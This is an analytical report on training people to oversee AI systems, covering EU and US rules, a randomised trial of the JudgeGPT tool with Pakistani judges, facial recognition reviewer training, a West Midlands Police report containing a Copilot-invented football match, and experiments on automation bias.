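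An inspector could start with the log when examining the two-person check. The log can prove that two people confirmed a match, but not that the second looked at the faces before agreeing with the first. If it records times, the inspector could look for second confirmations made within a few seconds, or for a checker who has never disagreed in thousands of cases. Either pattern would justify a test with known false matches, though neither would prove carelessness.

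Penalties will vary as well. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them, which would include Article 4. National authorities supervise most deployers, and each member state sets its own rules on penalties within the Act's limits.

### The US federal requirement

The US government has a comparable rule for its own agencies in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum replaced earlier risk categories with a single one, "high-impact AI", which the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as needing heightened due diligence. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the category covers systems whose outputs are a basis for consequential decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services.

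Agencies that use such systems must ensure "adequate human training and assessment", according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's summary, *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement*. Neither version of Article 4 mentions assessment, nor does Article 26(2), although "adequate" is as open to interpretation as "necessary". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually, even though they can report some ordinary uses of commercial software with a general certification.

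The memorandum binds federal agencies but not the private banks and hospitals that the EU Act also covers. But its sanction is more direct than a fine. The National Law Review reports that an agency must stop or pause a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements, and must publish any waiver with a justification. An agency that hasn't trained its operators should therefore stop using the system until it has, or explain publicly why it is still using it.

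## Judges: a randomised trial of AI training in Pakistan

Neither the EU nor the US rules specify what training has to achieve. Pakistan's judiciary is one of the few institutions that have run an experiment to find out what their training does. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, from 118 district courts. Every judge was offered a course, and most were also offered an AI assistant called JudgeGPT, usually with lessons on how to use it in their work.

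Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. When the randomised trial began, only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with ChatGPT or similar tools.

### The tool and the courses

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten best-matching passages along with the question. The answer has footnotes that link to those passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it receives. These steps make invented citations less likely but can't rule them out. Pakistan's Supreme Court has cautioned judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references.

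The *targeted course* taught judges to use the tool in their own work. It consisted of six 90-minute lectures on Zoom over three weeks, held in the evening after court hours, along with quizzes, a final project and five home assignments that required AI. Elliott Ash, one of the trial's authors, gave the lectures. He explained which tasks suit a language model and showed examples of helpful and problematic answers. The judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and repeatedly had to check the output against its sources. The course also warned them that models are especially prone to make up answers to open-ended legal questions, meaning general ones that aren't tied to a particular law or precedent.

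The *general course* had the same lecturer and number of lectures and assignments. It covered legal search tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT. One group took this course and received JudgeGPT, while a control group took it without receiving the tool. The control judges could earn the same certificate as everyone else.

The judges started in three waves:

| Start of course | JudgeGPT and targeted course | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only (control) |
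|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 487 | – | – |
| September 2024 | 492 | – | – |
| February 2025 | 218 | 180 | 182 |
| Total | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |

The groups are so unequal because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, wanted more of them to get the tool and the targeted course, both of which were in high demand.

The researchers also changed the design after registering the trial. In an early registry entry, Ash and Mehmood expected about 800 judges. The original plan had two groups, one of which would wait for its training. An April 2024 update, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), scheduled that training for November 2024, but according to the plan of 30 October, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), it took place in September. The general course appeared only in the third wave. Mehmood and colleagues explain that the judiciary asked for a second round of recruitment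 and that they had to adapt to its requirements. They reprint the registered plan and list their departures from it.

The 979 judges in the first two waves signed up in February 2024, and a lottery decided only whether they started in March or later. Apparently none of them could have ended up in the control group, which came from a later round of volunteers. Because of the change, when the researchers compare all 1,197 judges assigned the targeted course with the 182 control judges, they are mostly comparing people who volunteered at different times.

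### How judges used JudgeGPT

Judges assigned JudgeGPT and the targeted course logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than control judges, who had no access. Judges assigned JudgeGPT and the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts than control judges.

Much of this gap seems to arise because the first wave had access to JudgeGPT for longer. The average of 46.5 logins per judge implies about 72,500 logins in total, close to the 73,400 recorded in the monthly usage figures up to the end of April 2025. The prompt totals also match at that date. If the count stopped then, the first wave had had JudgeGPT for more than a year and the general-course group for only two or three months.

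It is fairer to compare the groups at the same number of weeks after each got access. By week 40, judges in the targeted course had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, against about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for those in the general course. Some of this gap is due to homework, because the targeted course's assignments required AI, but the gap kept widening long after the three weeks of lectures. Use eventually fell, from 692 of 1,326 account holders logging in at least once in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 in May 2026.

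The targeted course also changed what judges used JudgeGPT for. Compared with the general-course group, they used it more to improve their own text and summarise documents, and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions. This shift is the clearest sign that they took in what the course taught. It is also a sensible way to reduce risk, because JudgeGPT has fewer chances to invent a precedent when it is correcting grammar. But avoiding errors is different from catching them, and open-ended legal questions, the riskier use, still made up about 40% of an average judge's conversations across both groups with access.

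In about a fifth of prompts, judges delegated a substantial part of their job to JudgeGPT, which Mehmood and colleagues define as asking it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion without giving it much direction. For example, one judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should be decided.

The follow-up survey is weaker evidence for the targeted course than the logs are. In the control group, 55% said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, so many judges were evidently using other chatbots. The figure was 13 percentage points higher among judges assigned JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and about 5 points higher among those assigned JudgeGPT and the general course. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance. Support for using AI in judicial work rose by the same amount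 in both groups, about 0.22 points on a four-point scale.

Response rates also differed. The survey analysis includes about 73% of the targeted-course group, 53% of the general-course group with access and 58% of the control group. When Mehmood and colleagues trimmed the results to allow for the most unfavourable pattern of non-response, the targeted course's effect on weekly use stayed positive, at between 2 and 32 points.

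The third wave offers the cleanest test because a lottery assigned judges to all three groups. The researchers report survey results for this wave separately, but not login data. Weekly use was 7.7 points higher than in the control group for judges assigned the targeted course and 6.8 points higher for those assigned JudgeGPT and the general course. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. In the first wave, the corresponding effect of the targeted course was 20.8 points. Mehmood and colleagues describe the waves as broadly similar and note that smaller samples give less precise estimates, but the third-wave estimate is also much smaller than the first-wave one.

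That may have an innocent explanation. The first wave may have contained the keenest judges, or the habit may take time to form. The control judges may also have had the tool by the time they answered the survey. Registered accounts rose by 183 in June 2025, around the time of the survey, and the control group was almost exactly that size. Whatever the reason, the trial gives good grounds to think that judges who took the targeted course used JudgeGPT more and in different ways, but it doesn't show how much of the difference the course caused.

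### Cases resolved

The result that attracted most attention concerns the courts' output. Pakistan publishes the number of cases resolved per district, not per judge, so Mehmood and colleagues worked out what share of each district's judges had been assigned to the first wave. They then tested whether output rose more in 2024, compared with the three years before, in districts where this share was higher. They adjusted for the number of sitting judges and vacancies. The estimated effect of going from no judges to all judges was 9,239 extra cases a year. In the median district, about 20% of judges were in the first wave, which gives:

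9,239 × 0.20 ≈ 1,848 extra cases a year

1,848 ÷ 29,201 ≈ 6.3% of the average district's annual total

Even if this is right, it can't show that the training mattered. In 2024, every judge in the trial who had JudgeGPT had also been assigned the targeted course, because the general-course group didn't start until February 2025. The extra cases could come from the tool, the course or the combination. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that without training "most of the gains disappear", but that can only refer to how much judges used the tool, because nobody has measured court output when judges get JudgeGPT without the targeted course.

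The lottery decided which volunteers started in March 2024, but not how many judges volunteered in each district, so districts were not randomised. If 40% of a district's judges signed up, about 20% of its judges would have been in the first wave; if 10% signed up, about 5% would have been. The comparison is therefore partly between districts with a high proportion of volunteers and districts with a low one, and those with more volunteers may have been changing in other ways. A better analysis would compare districts with the same proportion of volunteers, where only the lottery would explain differences in the share of judges in the first wave.

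Mehmood and colleagues reply that districts with more first-wave judges did not differ noticeably from the others beforehand in caseload, staffing or appeals, and had followed similar trends. This helps, but the court statistics are volatile. Nationally, the courts resolved 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. The analysis removes changes that affect all districts equally, but if the cause of the 2024 surge was concentrated in districts with many volunteers, it could easily produce a 6% difference.

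The key variable, the share of treated judges, is also wrong, at least in the paper's summary of it. Its average is 1.68 and its maximum is 48, but no share can exceed 1. The true average should be near 0.2, since the first wave had 487 judges and the districts had about 2,400 in total. This could be a slip in one table, but the estimate is also suspiciously precise. If the share varied between districts by about 0.2, as stated in the text, a rough calculation puts the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) at about 9,000 cases. The paper's figure is 600, which is much closer to what the faulty values would produce. If those values did enter the analysis, a few districts with impossible shares may largely have determined the result.

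Two of the robustness checks suggest that this doesn't explain everything. The estimate stays positive when the researchers leave out any one region, and output rose more in 2024 in districts above the median share than in those below it. A third check is less reassuring. When the researchers used the logarithm of the number of treated judges instead of the share, the estimate was positive but only borderline significant. It was also very large, implying that doubling the number of treated judges would add about 15,000 cases a year, half of an average district's output.

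The main estimate is also hard to reconcile with the logs. The researchers calculate that it amounts to 38.5 more cases resolved per treated judge each month, a gain of a third. From March to August 2024, when judges in the first wave were almost the only people using JudgeGPT, they averaged about ten conversations a month each, including homework. Nearly four extra cases per conversation is difficult to believe, even if a good template might speed up many routine orders. It seems plausible that JudgeGPT helped courts resolve somewhat more cases, but the figure of 1,848 deserves little confidence until someone has checked the data behind it.

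The same goes for the estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent, which assumes that eight judges with the tool can do the work of ten without it. The calculation includes computing costs but not labour, so it leaves out the cost of teaching. Mehmood and colleagues say the figure is not a full comparison of costs and benefits.

### Appeals and the quality of judgments

To check whether faster courts were producing worse judgments, the researchers first looked at appeals within the district courts, which average about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. In a district where 20% of judges were in the first wave, appeals fell by an estimated 0.2 per 1,000 or less. That fall is too small to matter and could be chance, but there is no sign of a rise. Appeals are a weak test of accuracy, however, because the losing party has to notice a mistake and be able to afford to challenge it. Mehmood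 and colleagues could not yet look at reversals by the High Courts, which may take several years to appear.

They also collected about 4,000 judgments participants had written before and after the courses. AI-detection software attributed more of the later judgments to AI if the judge had JudgeGPT, as one would expect. Length and readability barely changed. The researchers then had another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, compare pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the courses and one from after, without telling it which was which. It preferred the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and in 42% for the control group.

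To compare the model's preferences with expert judgment, Mehmood and colleagues gave 90 of the pairs to two Pakistani lawyers, who also didn't know which judgment came first. Leaving out ties, the lawyers' choices matched the model's 70.6% of the time and each other's 73.0% of the time. When the two lawyers agreed on the better judgment, the model chose the same one in 75.9% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, so the model captures part of what lawyers mean by quality. It can stand in for one lawyer about as well as another lawyer could, although even the lawyers agreed only loosely with each other.

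But the apparent improvement is uncertain. It is based on 259 judges, and a cautious test of whether JudgeGPT had any effect on the ratings in either group gives a p-value of 0.19. The judges also handed in their own judgments as part of the course, so they may have chosen their best work. The researchers had planned to get random samples from the academy instead.

Mehmood and colleagues warn in their discussion of ethics that access to AI without the targeted course may reduce the quality of judgments, but their results don't show this. The estimate for judges with JudgeGPT and the general course is higher than for those with the targeted course, though it is too imprecise to be much evidence either way.

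None of these measures shows whether judges caught false citations. The criteria for comparing judgments included clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning, and a judgment can do well on all of them while relying on a precedent that doesn't exist. The researchers also counted references to statutes and precedents. They estimate that judges with the targeted course included about three fewer per judgment, against a control average of 7.4, but the margin of error is wide. Even a clear fall could mean that judges were removing false references or that they were doing less research.

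When they registered the trial, Ash and Mehmood described the system, especially with the training, as protected against hallucination and false citations. That claim remains untested. In Kirkpatrick's terms, the trial measured reaction, behaviour and results but did not measure learning, the level where a test of error-catching belongs. The researchers could have given all three groups the same draft judgments with planted errors, such as a real case cited for something it never decided, and counted how many each group found. A trial with AI-trained physicians, also in Pakistan, planted errors in AI advice. Ash and Mehmood could still look up the citations in the 4,000 judgments they already have, which would at least show whether false ones got through.

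The results may not apply to judges elsewhere. The participants were volunteers in courts with heavy caseloads and little research support, and a judge with a law clerk has less to gain from a tool that summarises documents. The technology has also advanced since GPT-4. The Decoder argues that today's models hallucinate less and that the productivity gains are therefore probably a minimum. That may be true for output, but it is harder to stay alert for rarer errors, so a better model could make the course's verification training more important.

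### Training for judges in the United States

New York has gone further than Pakistan by requiring AI training for every judge and employee of its state courts. *From Process to Evidence* describes an interim policy that covers all of them, written by an advisory committee of judges, administrators, lawyers and academics that the court system set up in April 2024. The committee has also advised that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate AI output before relying on it. By that standard, a judge who has decided to grant bail may ask AI to draft the order, but may not ask it whether to grant bail, as some JudgeGPT users did.

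The New York court system's technology division decides which AI tools staff may use. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), its approval means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. Judges therefore have to work out for themselves whether an approved tool is fit for legal research or only for tidying up prose. Pakistan's targeted course taught that distinction, and the chat logs suggest that judges can learn it in a few weeks.

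New York's policy does not cover federal judges, many of whom already use AI. In a recent survey cited in *From Process to Evidence*, more than 60% of the 112 respondents said they used at least one AI tool, and 30% said they used AI for legal research. With so few respondents, the figures may not represent the whole federal bench. Sawicki (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 in June that court systems around the country were optimistic about generative AI, but that training, resources and rules remained "scattershot", raising concerns that gaps in judges' knowledge could lead to mistakes.

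## Police: training to check facial recognition matches

A police officer who doubts a facial recognition match often has only two photographs to compare, whereas a judge who doubts a citation can look it up. People find it surprisingly hard to tell whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person, and many agencies send staff on courses to get better at it. Researchers have tested some of these courses against control groups, so the evidence on what training achieves is stronger than it was for judges.

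### From search to arrest

Police start with a *probe image*, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Software compares it with a database of mugshots or driving licence photos and returns a ranked *candidate list* of the most similar faces. A reviewer compares these faces with the probe image and picks one or none. If the reviewer picks one, an investigator gets that person's name. The name is only a lead, so the investigator has to look for independent evidence that the person committed the crime.

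Each step has its own errors. An officer may submit an image that is too dark or blurred to search, and a course can teach officers to recognise such images. The software may leave the offender off the list, or the offender may not be in the database. Training can't fix either problem, but it can prepare reviewers to answer "none of these" when the list is full of lookalikes. When the offender is on the list, a reviewer may still pick a lookalike or overlook the right face, and learning to compare faces better would reduce both errors.

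Investigators typically err by treating a match as an identification rather than a lead. A photo lineup can make this worse. The software chose the suspect because he resembles the man in the video, so a witness who picks him out from among less similar faces may be reacting to the same resemblance, and the choice may add no independent evidence. A course can explain this in a few minutes. It can also teach investigators to tell the judge about weaknesses in the match when they apply for a warrant.

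### How well people search a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people review the software's matches. They used Australian passport data, but the task is much like a police reviewer's. An official checks whether a passport applicant already has a passport under another name. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photos. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say the applicant was absent.

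The 24 passport officers, who used this software in their daily work, got 48.1% of the lists right, and the 48 untrained people got 47.6%. Someone who rejected every list would have scored 50% without catching any fraudsters. The officers had been in the job for eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better.

Seven specialist facial examiners, who investigate suspected fraud and have had much more training, got 69.1% right. They overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else, but they picked a wrong face, the error that can lead to a wrongful arrest, much less often. Because only seven were tested, the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 53% to 85%. White and colleagues also can't tell whether training made the examiners better. The passport office had no formal selection test, but people who found they were good at the work may have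 been more likely to stay.

The experiment also suggests that a bigger database can make the reviewer's job harder, because a search of a million photos turns up closer lookalikes than a search of a thousand. The participants made more errors than people in earlier studies who compared faces from small, hand-picked sets, including when the right person was not on the list.

### Whether the courses work

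Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses from a biometrics company and government agencies in four countries. All taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult, and only two cited research on error rates.

The researchers then tested four of the courses. Before and after each course, trainees judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person. A control group did the same before and after a comparison course.

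| Course | Trainees | Control group | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, 1 hour each | 60 psychology students | 30 students on a workplace safety course | None found on three tests |
| Half a day, in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | 42 online workers on a conflict resolution course | None found on three tests |
| Three days, in person | 32 officers and civilian staff of a UK police service | 20 students on face-matching lessons already known to be ineffective | Small gains on two tests, none on realistic casework |

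For the one-hour courses, the results were 33 to 111 times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one. For the half-day course, they were 5 to 14 times more likely. Yet 93% of the half-day trainees believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of the control group. The trainees answered before the second round of tests, so they could judge only from their experience of the course.

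The three-day course is the most relevant to police work, because it taught the slow, systematic method that forensic examiners use. Trainees then scored 93% on a standard test with good studio photos. On pairs that resembled their casework, such as a mugshot beside a frame from a security camera, they scored 72%, compared with 71% for the untrained students. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor images may not contain enough detail for the method to help. This is plausible, but detectives often have to work with poor images.

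The evidence for gains on the other tests is weak, because both gains only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance and the researchers had not originally planned to look at one of them. However, 32 trainees and 24 pairs of casework photos are too few to rule out a small benefit. The control groups for the two in-person courses also came from different populations, and staff were not randomly assigned to training.

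People may still be able to learn to compare faces through other kinds of training. Examiners receive longer training than any of these courses offers, and senior colleagues mentor them for years. Towler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were weaker at comparing faces worked with stronger ones and then did better on their own. An agency might get more from pairing staff in this way than from another half-day of anatomy training, although these studies didn't compare the two.

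### Training on selected features

A newer approach teaches people which features to look at. Researchers asked forensic examiners to rate the similarity of eleven features in pairs of photos. The examiners' ratings of ears and of facial marks, such as scars and moles, best predicted whether both photos showed the same person. Novices undervalued both features. According to *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, a course based on this finding raised novices' accuracy by 6%, almost half the examiners' advantage over them.

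This training is more promising than the older courses, but police need to know which errors it removes. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* describes an earlier experiment in which people who rated features before deciding got better at recognising that two photos showed the same person, but not at noticing that two photos showed different people. An investigator needs the second skill to avoid a false match when the candidate list includes a lookalike. Ears and moles are also among the first details lost when a video is blurred or the person wears a hat.

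### Selecting people with natural ability

Agencies could instead choose reviewers who are already good at the task. In the candidate-list experiment, individual passport officers and examiners scored from 20% to 85%. In an earlier study by the same research group, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photos with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but neither experience nor training explained which ones.

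White and colleagues recommend testing staff on simulations of their own work and choosing those who score highest, because other research has found that people who do well on one face-matching test tend to do well on others. Testing staff this way is cheap, and the differences between individuals are far larger than any effect of the courses. But an agency would need to retest the people it chose, since some will have scored well partly by luck.

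### How an algorithm's verdict sways the reviewer

People in these tests judged the photos without being told what anyone else had concluded, whereas a reviewer at work usually knows the software's result. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were, and told some of them that a computer or a person had already decided whether the faces matched. The earlier decision swayed their ratings, and it made no difference whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. In the EU's two-person check on biometric matches, a second officer who sees the first one's verdict may therefore be swayed by it.

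Telling people to ignore an algorithm's verdict doesn't seem to stop them from following it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment with a fictitious algorithm that was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. Participants followed its labels despite instructions to disregard them. As the title indicates, people rely on the algorithm more when they are short of time.

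*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people, on average, matched faces more accurately with help from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. But they did worse than the system would have done alone, because they overruled some of its correct decisions and let errors through. This is a serious failure if the reviewer's purpose is to catch the system's mistakes.

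All these experiments used single pairs of faces. A ranked list may influence reviewers differently, but White and colleagues could not measure this because they shuffled the candidates. Police could avoid much of the problem by hiding the ranking and similarity scores until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, much as DWP hides its fraud score from caseworkers.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

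In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, in front of his wife and young daughters for stealing watches, a crime he had not committed. Facial recognition software had wrongly linked his driving licence photo to a 2018 video of a shoplifter, as the Associated Press journalist Ed White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

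Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* sets out the allegations that the detective left information out of his application for an arrest warrant, which misled the magistrate, and that the city had neither a policy on facial recognition nor training on its dangers. In a statement quoted in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement*, the police department partly agreed. It said that general policies on technology, identification and arrests guided officers at the time, and that it wrote a specific policy afterwards.

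The case ended in a settlement in June 2024. The city paid $300,000 and accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Williams and the ACLU got some but not all of what they had hoped for.

Two of the rules limit what investigators may do with a match. Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024) explains that officers may not arrest someone based solely on a search result or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. They also may not hold a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. The ACLU's Michigan branch says that every wrongful arrest from this technology in Detroit resulted from a lineup based only on a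 facial recognition lead.

Under a third rule, described in ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, the examiners who run the searches must tell detectives, courts and lawyers what made a search less reliable. The settlement also requires training for officers on the technology's risks, including that it misidentifies people of colour more often than others.

The rule on lineups does not depend on training. A detective who has never heard of a false match can follow it, and a supervisor can check the case file to see whether he did. The rule would work even if every reviewer remained as poor at comparing faces as the passport officers were. But the software and the reviewer could still pick out the wrong man, and officers might question him or search his home.

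Training matters most where a rule leaves room for judgment, such as when an officer has to decide what counts as independent evidence. A phone record that places the suspect in the shop would qualify, but the opinion of a security guard who has only watched the same video should not. The lesson on race is harder to apply. Knowing that errors are more common for Black suspects may make a detective more cautious about all matches to Black suspects, but it does not help her tell which matches are wrong.

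The settlement also requires an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. This could reveal how often the old practice went wrong. But because the rules and the training started at the same time, a fall in wrongful arrests would not show how much the training contributed.

### Federal agents who searched without required training

Detroit was not unusual in starting to use the technology before it trained anyone. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial and nonprofit facial recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) reports that all seven began without requiring any training. Records from six of them show a total of about 60,000 searches made while no training was required,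 though some of the agents may have taken a course voluntarily.

Ten of the 196 FBI employees who had used one facial recognition service had completed facial recognition training. The FBI only recommended the training, but officials had told the bureau's own ethics and privacy reviewers that certain staff were required to take it, and the reviewers relied on that claim.

Much has changed since then, at least in official policy. In December 2023 the FBI made training compulsory for staff who use these services. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the US immigration enforcement agency, now gives accounts with the facial recognition company Clearview AI only to trained staff and checks the list of accounts every year. Customs and Border Protection stopped using its two services and introduced a compulsory online course for staff who plan to use any such service. GAO has closed all its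 training recommendations as implemented. The three recommendations still open at their latest updates, in June 2025 and January 2026, concerned privacy.

It is less clear that the training will prevent false matches. FBI policy requires its course to follow the guidance of the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body of government agencies that sets standards for face comparison. Towler and colleagues point out that this guidance cites no research showing that the recommended training works, and the short courses that failed their tests complied with it. The FBI's course may be better than those. However, GAO recommended only a training requirement, which an agency can meet without measuring anyone's accuracy.

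Such a course could still be useful if it taught agents when not to search and what to do with a result. Towler and colleagues tested only whether people got better at comparing faces, not whether they became more careful investigators.

### A football match that never took place

Police forces also increasingly use general AI assistants, which require a different kind of check. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the emergency services, on a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group recommended barring Maccabi's supporters. A police report dated 24 October described a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

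Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, looked into the affair for the government. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told him that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and said the same to a parliamentary committee on 6 January 2026. But another interviewee told inspectors that the false claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). Guildford then apologised to the committee in a letter quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, saying he had believed the claim came from a Google search and had only just learned that it came from Copilot.

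The advisory group first decided to exclude the fans on 16 October, eight days before the report, and Cooke found that the police's spoken briefing that day did not include the false match. Some accounts blame AI for the ban itself, and so go further than the evidence. The report still mattered because the group's chair intended to use it to reconsider the decision from scratch. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, said the report "underpinned" the ban, which seems inconsistent with Cooke's dates unless the IOPC meant the later reconsideration.

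Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and traces only this one to AI. According to the report, 5,000 Dutch police were deployed at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew only of a Maccabi fan whom others had thrown into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment. A course on Copilot would not have prevented most of these errors.

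Anyone could have caught the invented match by looking up West Ham's fixtures, but the force's procedure failed. Some of the material had bypassed its intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The IOPC is investigating a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating Guildford, who has since left the force, and three other officers. It has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

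The inspectorate's final report, in September 2026, mostly recommends better procedures for AI. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate wants chief constables to introduce quality checks on intelligence produced with AI, and members of safety advisory groups to declare when they have used AI. A declaration would have helped here, because commanders have more reason to doubt a fact labelled "Copilot" than one they believe came from an ordinary search.

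### What police now learn about AI

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, already offered an online course on the fundamentals of AI. Its guidance *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* says the course covers general principles, uses in police work and criminal misuse. In August 2026 the College added a course on Copilot, which takes about ten minutes, according to the College's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026). The Copilot course teaches officers to check an answer's source, ask whether the answer makes sense and consider what would happen if they relied on it. It also tells them that they remain accountable for whatever they use.

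The announcement gives no evidence that officers catch more errors after taking the course. Ten minutes may be enough to teach a rule, such as never copying a fact from Copilot without finding its source, but is unlikely to build a habit that officers keep under time pressure. The West Midlands report was written under such pressure, for an urgent meeting during a public row.

The College developed the course with PoliceAI, a new national centre with about 50 staff and £75 million over three years. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* says the centre will test and roll out AI tools and training for all 43 forces in England and Wales. The government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes in some detail how the centre will test AI models. In June 2026, however, officials were still working out how to monitor and evaluate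 the centre's own work.

The Copilot course also prohibits officers from using the tool for material that forms part of the evidential process unless their force has specifically approved it. This rule probably doesn't cover a risk assessment for a football match, because nobody was preparing a prosecution. If so, it would not have stopped the West Midlands search, and catching an error would have depended on someone checking the answer.

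## Doctors, officials and operators: experiments on catching AI errors

Checking an AI system's answer helps only if the checker can tell when it is wrong. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan planted errors in a chatbot's medical advice to test how well physicians who had taken a course on AI could spot them. Psychologists had run similar experiments with simulated aircraft and spacecraft long before chatbots existed. Unlike the physician trial, those older studies compared different kinds of training.

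### Trained physicians and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. For each patient, they could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. A computer randomly assigned 22 physicians to get unaltered recommendations. The other 22 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

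| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Under the trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning score included points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or contradicted each one, and sensible next steps.

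The averages cover all six cases, although the second group got bad advice in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses would have been about 29 points (2 × 14.4) in the flawed cases, and the second group's accuracy there about 62%. So these physicians probably still diagnosed most of the flawed cases correctly. Some may have done so because they never saw the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

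The trial can't show whether the course worked, because every physician took it. Without the course, physicians who got flawed advice might have scored 60%, which would mean it helped a great deal, or 73%, which would mean it did nothing. Akhtar and colleagues set out to measure automation bias, not to evaluate the course, and their plan had everyone complete the training first. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, also enrolled only people who had already trained in AI.

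The design had no group that worked without ChatGPT either. Physicians given flawed advice can do worse both because it misleads them and because they don't get good advice, which would have helped those who would otherwise miss the diagnosis. The 14-point gap combines these two effects, although the paper attributes it to automation bias.

The trial shows that even after 20 hours of teaching that included critical evaluation, physicians' performance still depends heavily on the quality of the advice. They may be more vulnerable at work, where a chatbot's errors are probably rarer than the trial's three in six and do less to keep people alert.

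### Wrong instructions and missing alarms

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Their main task was to follow a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

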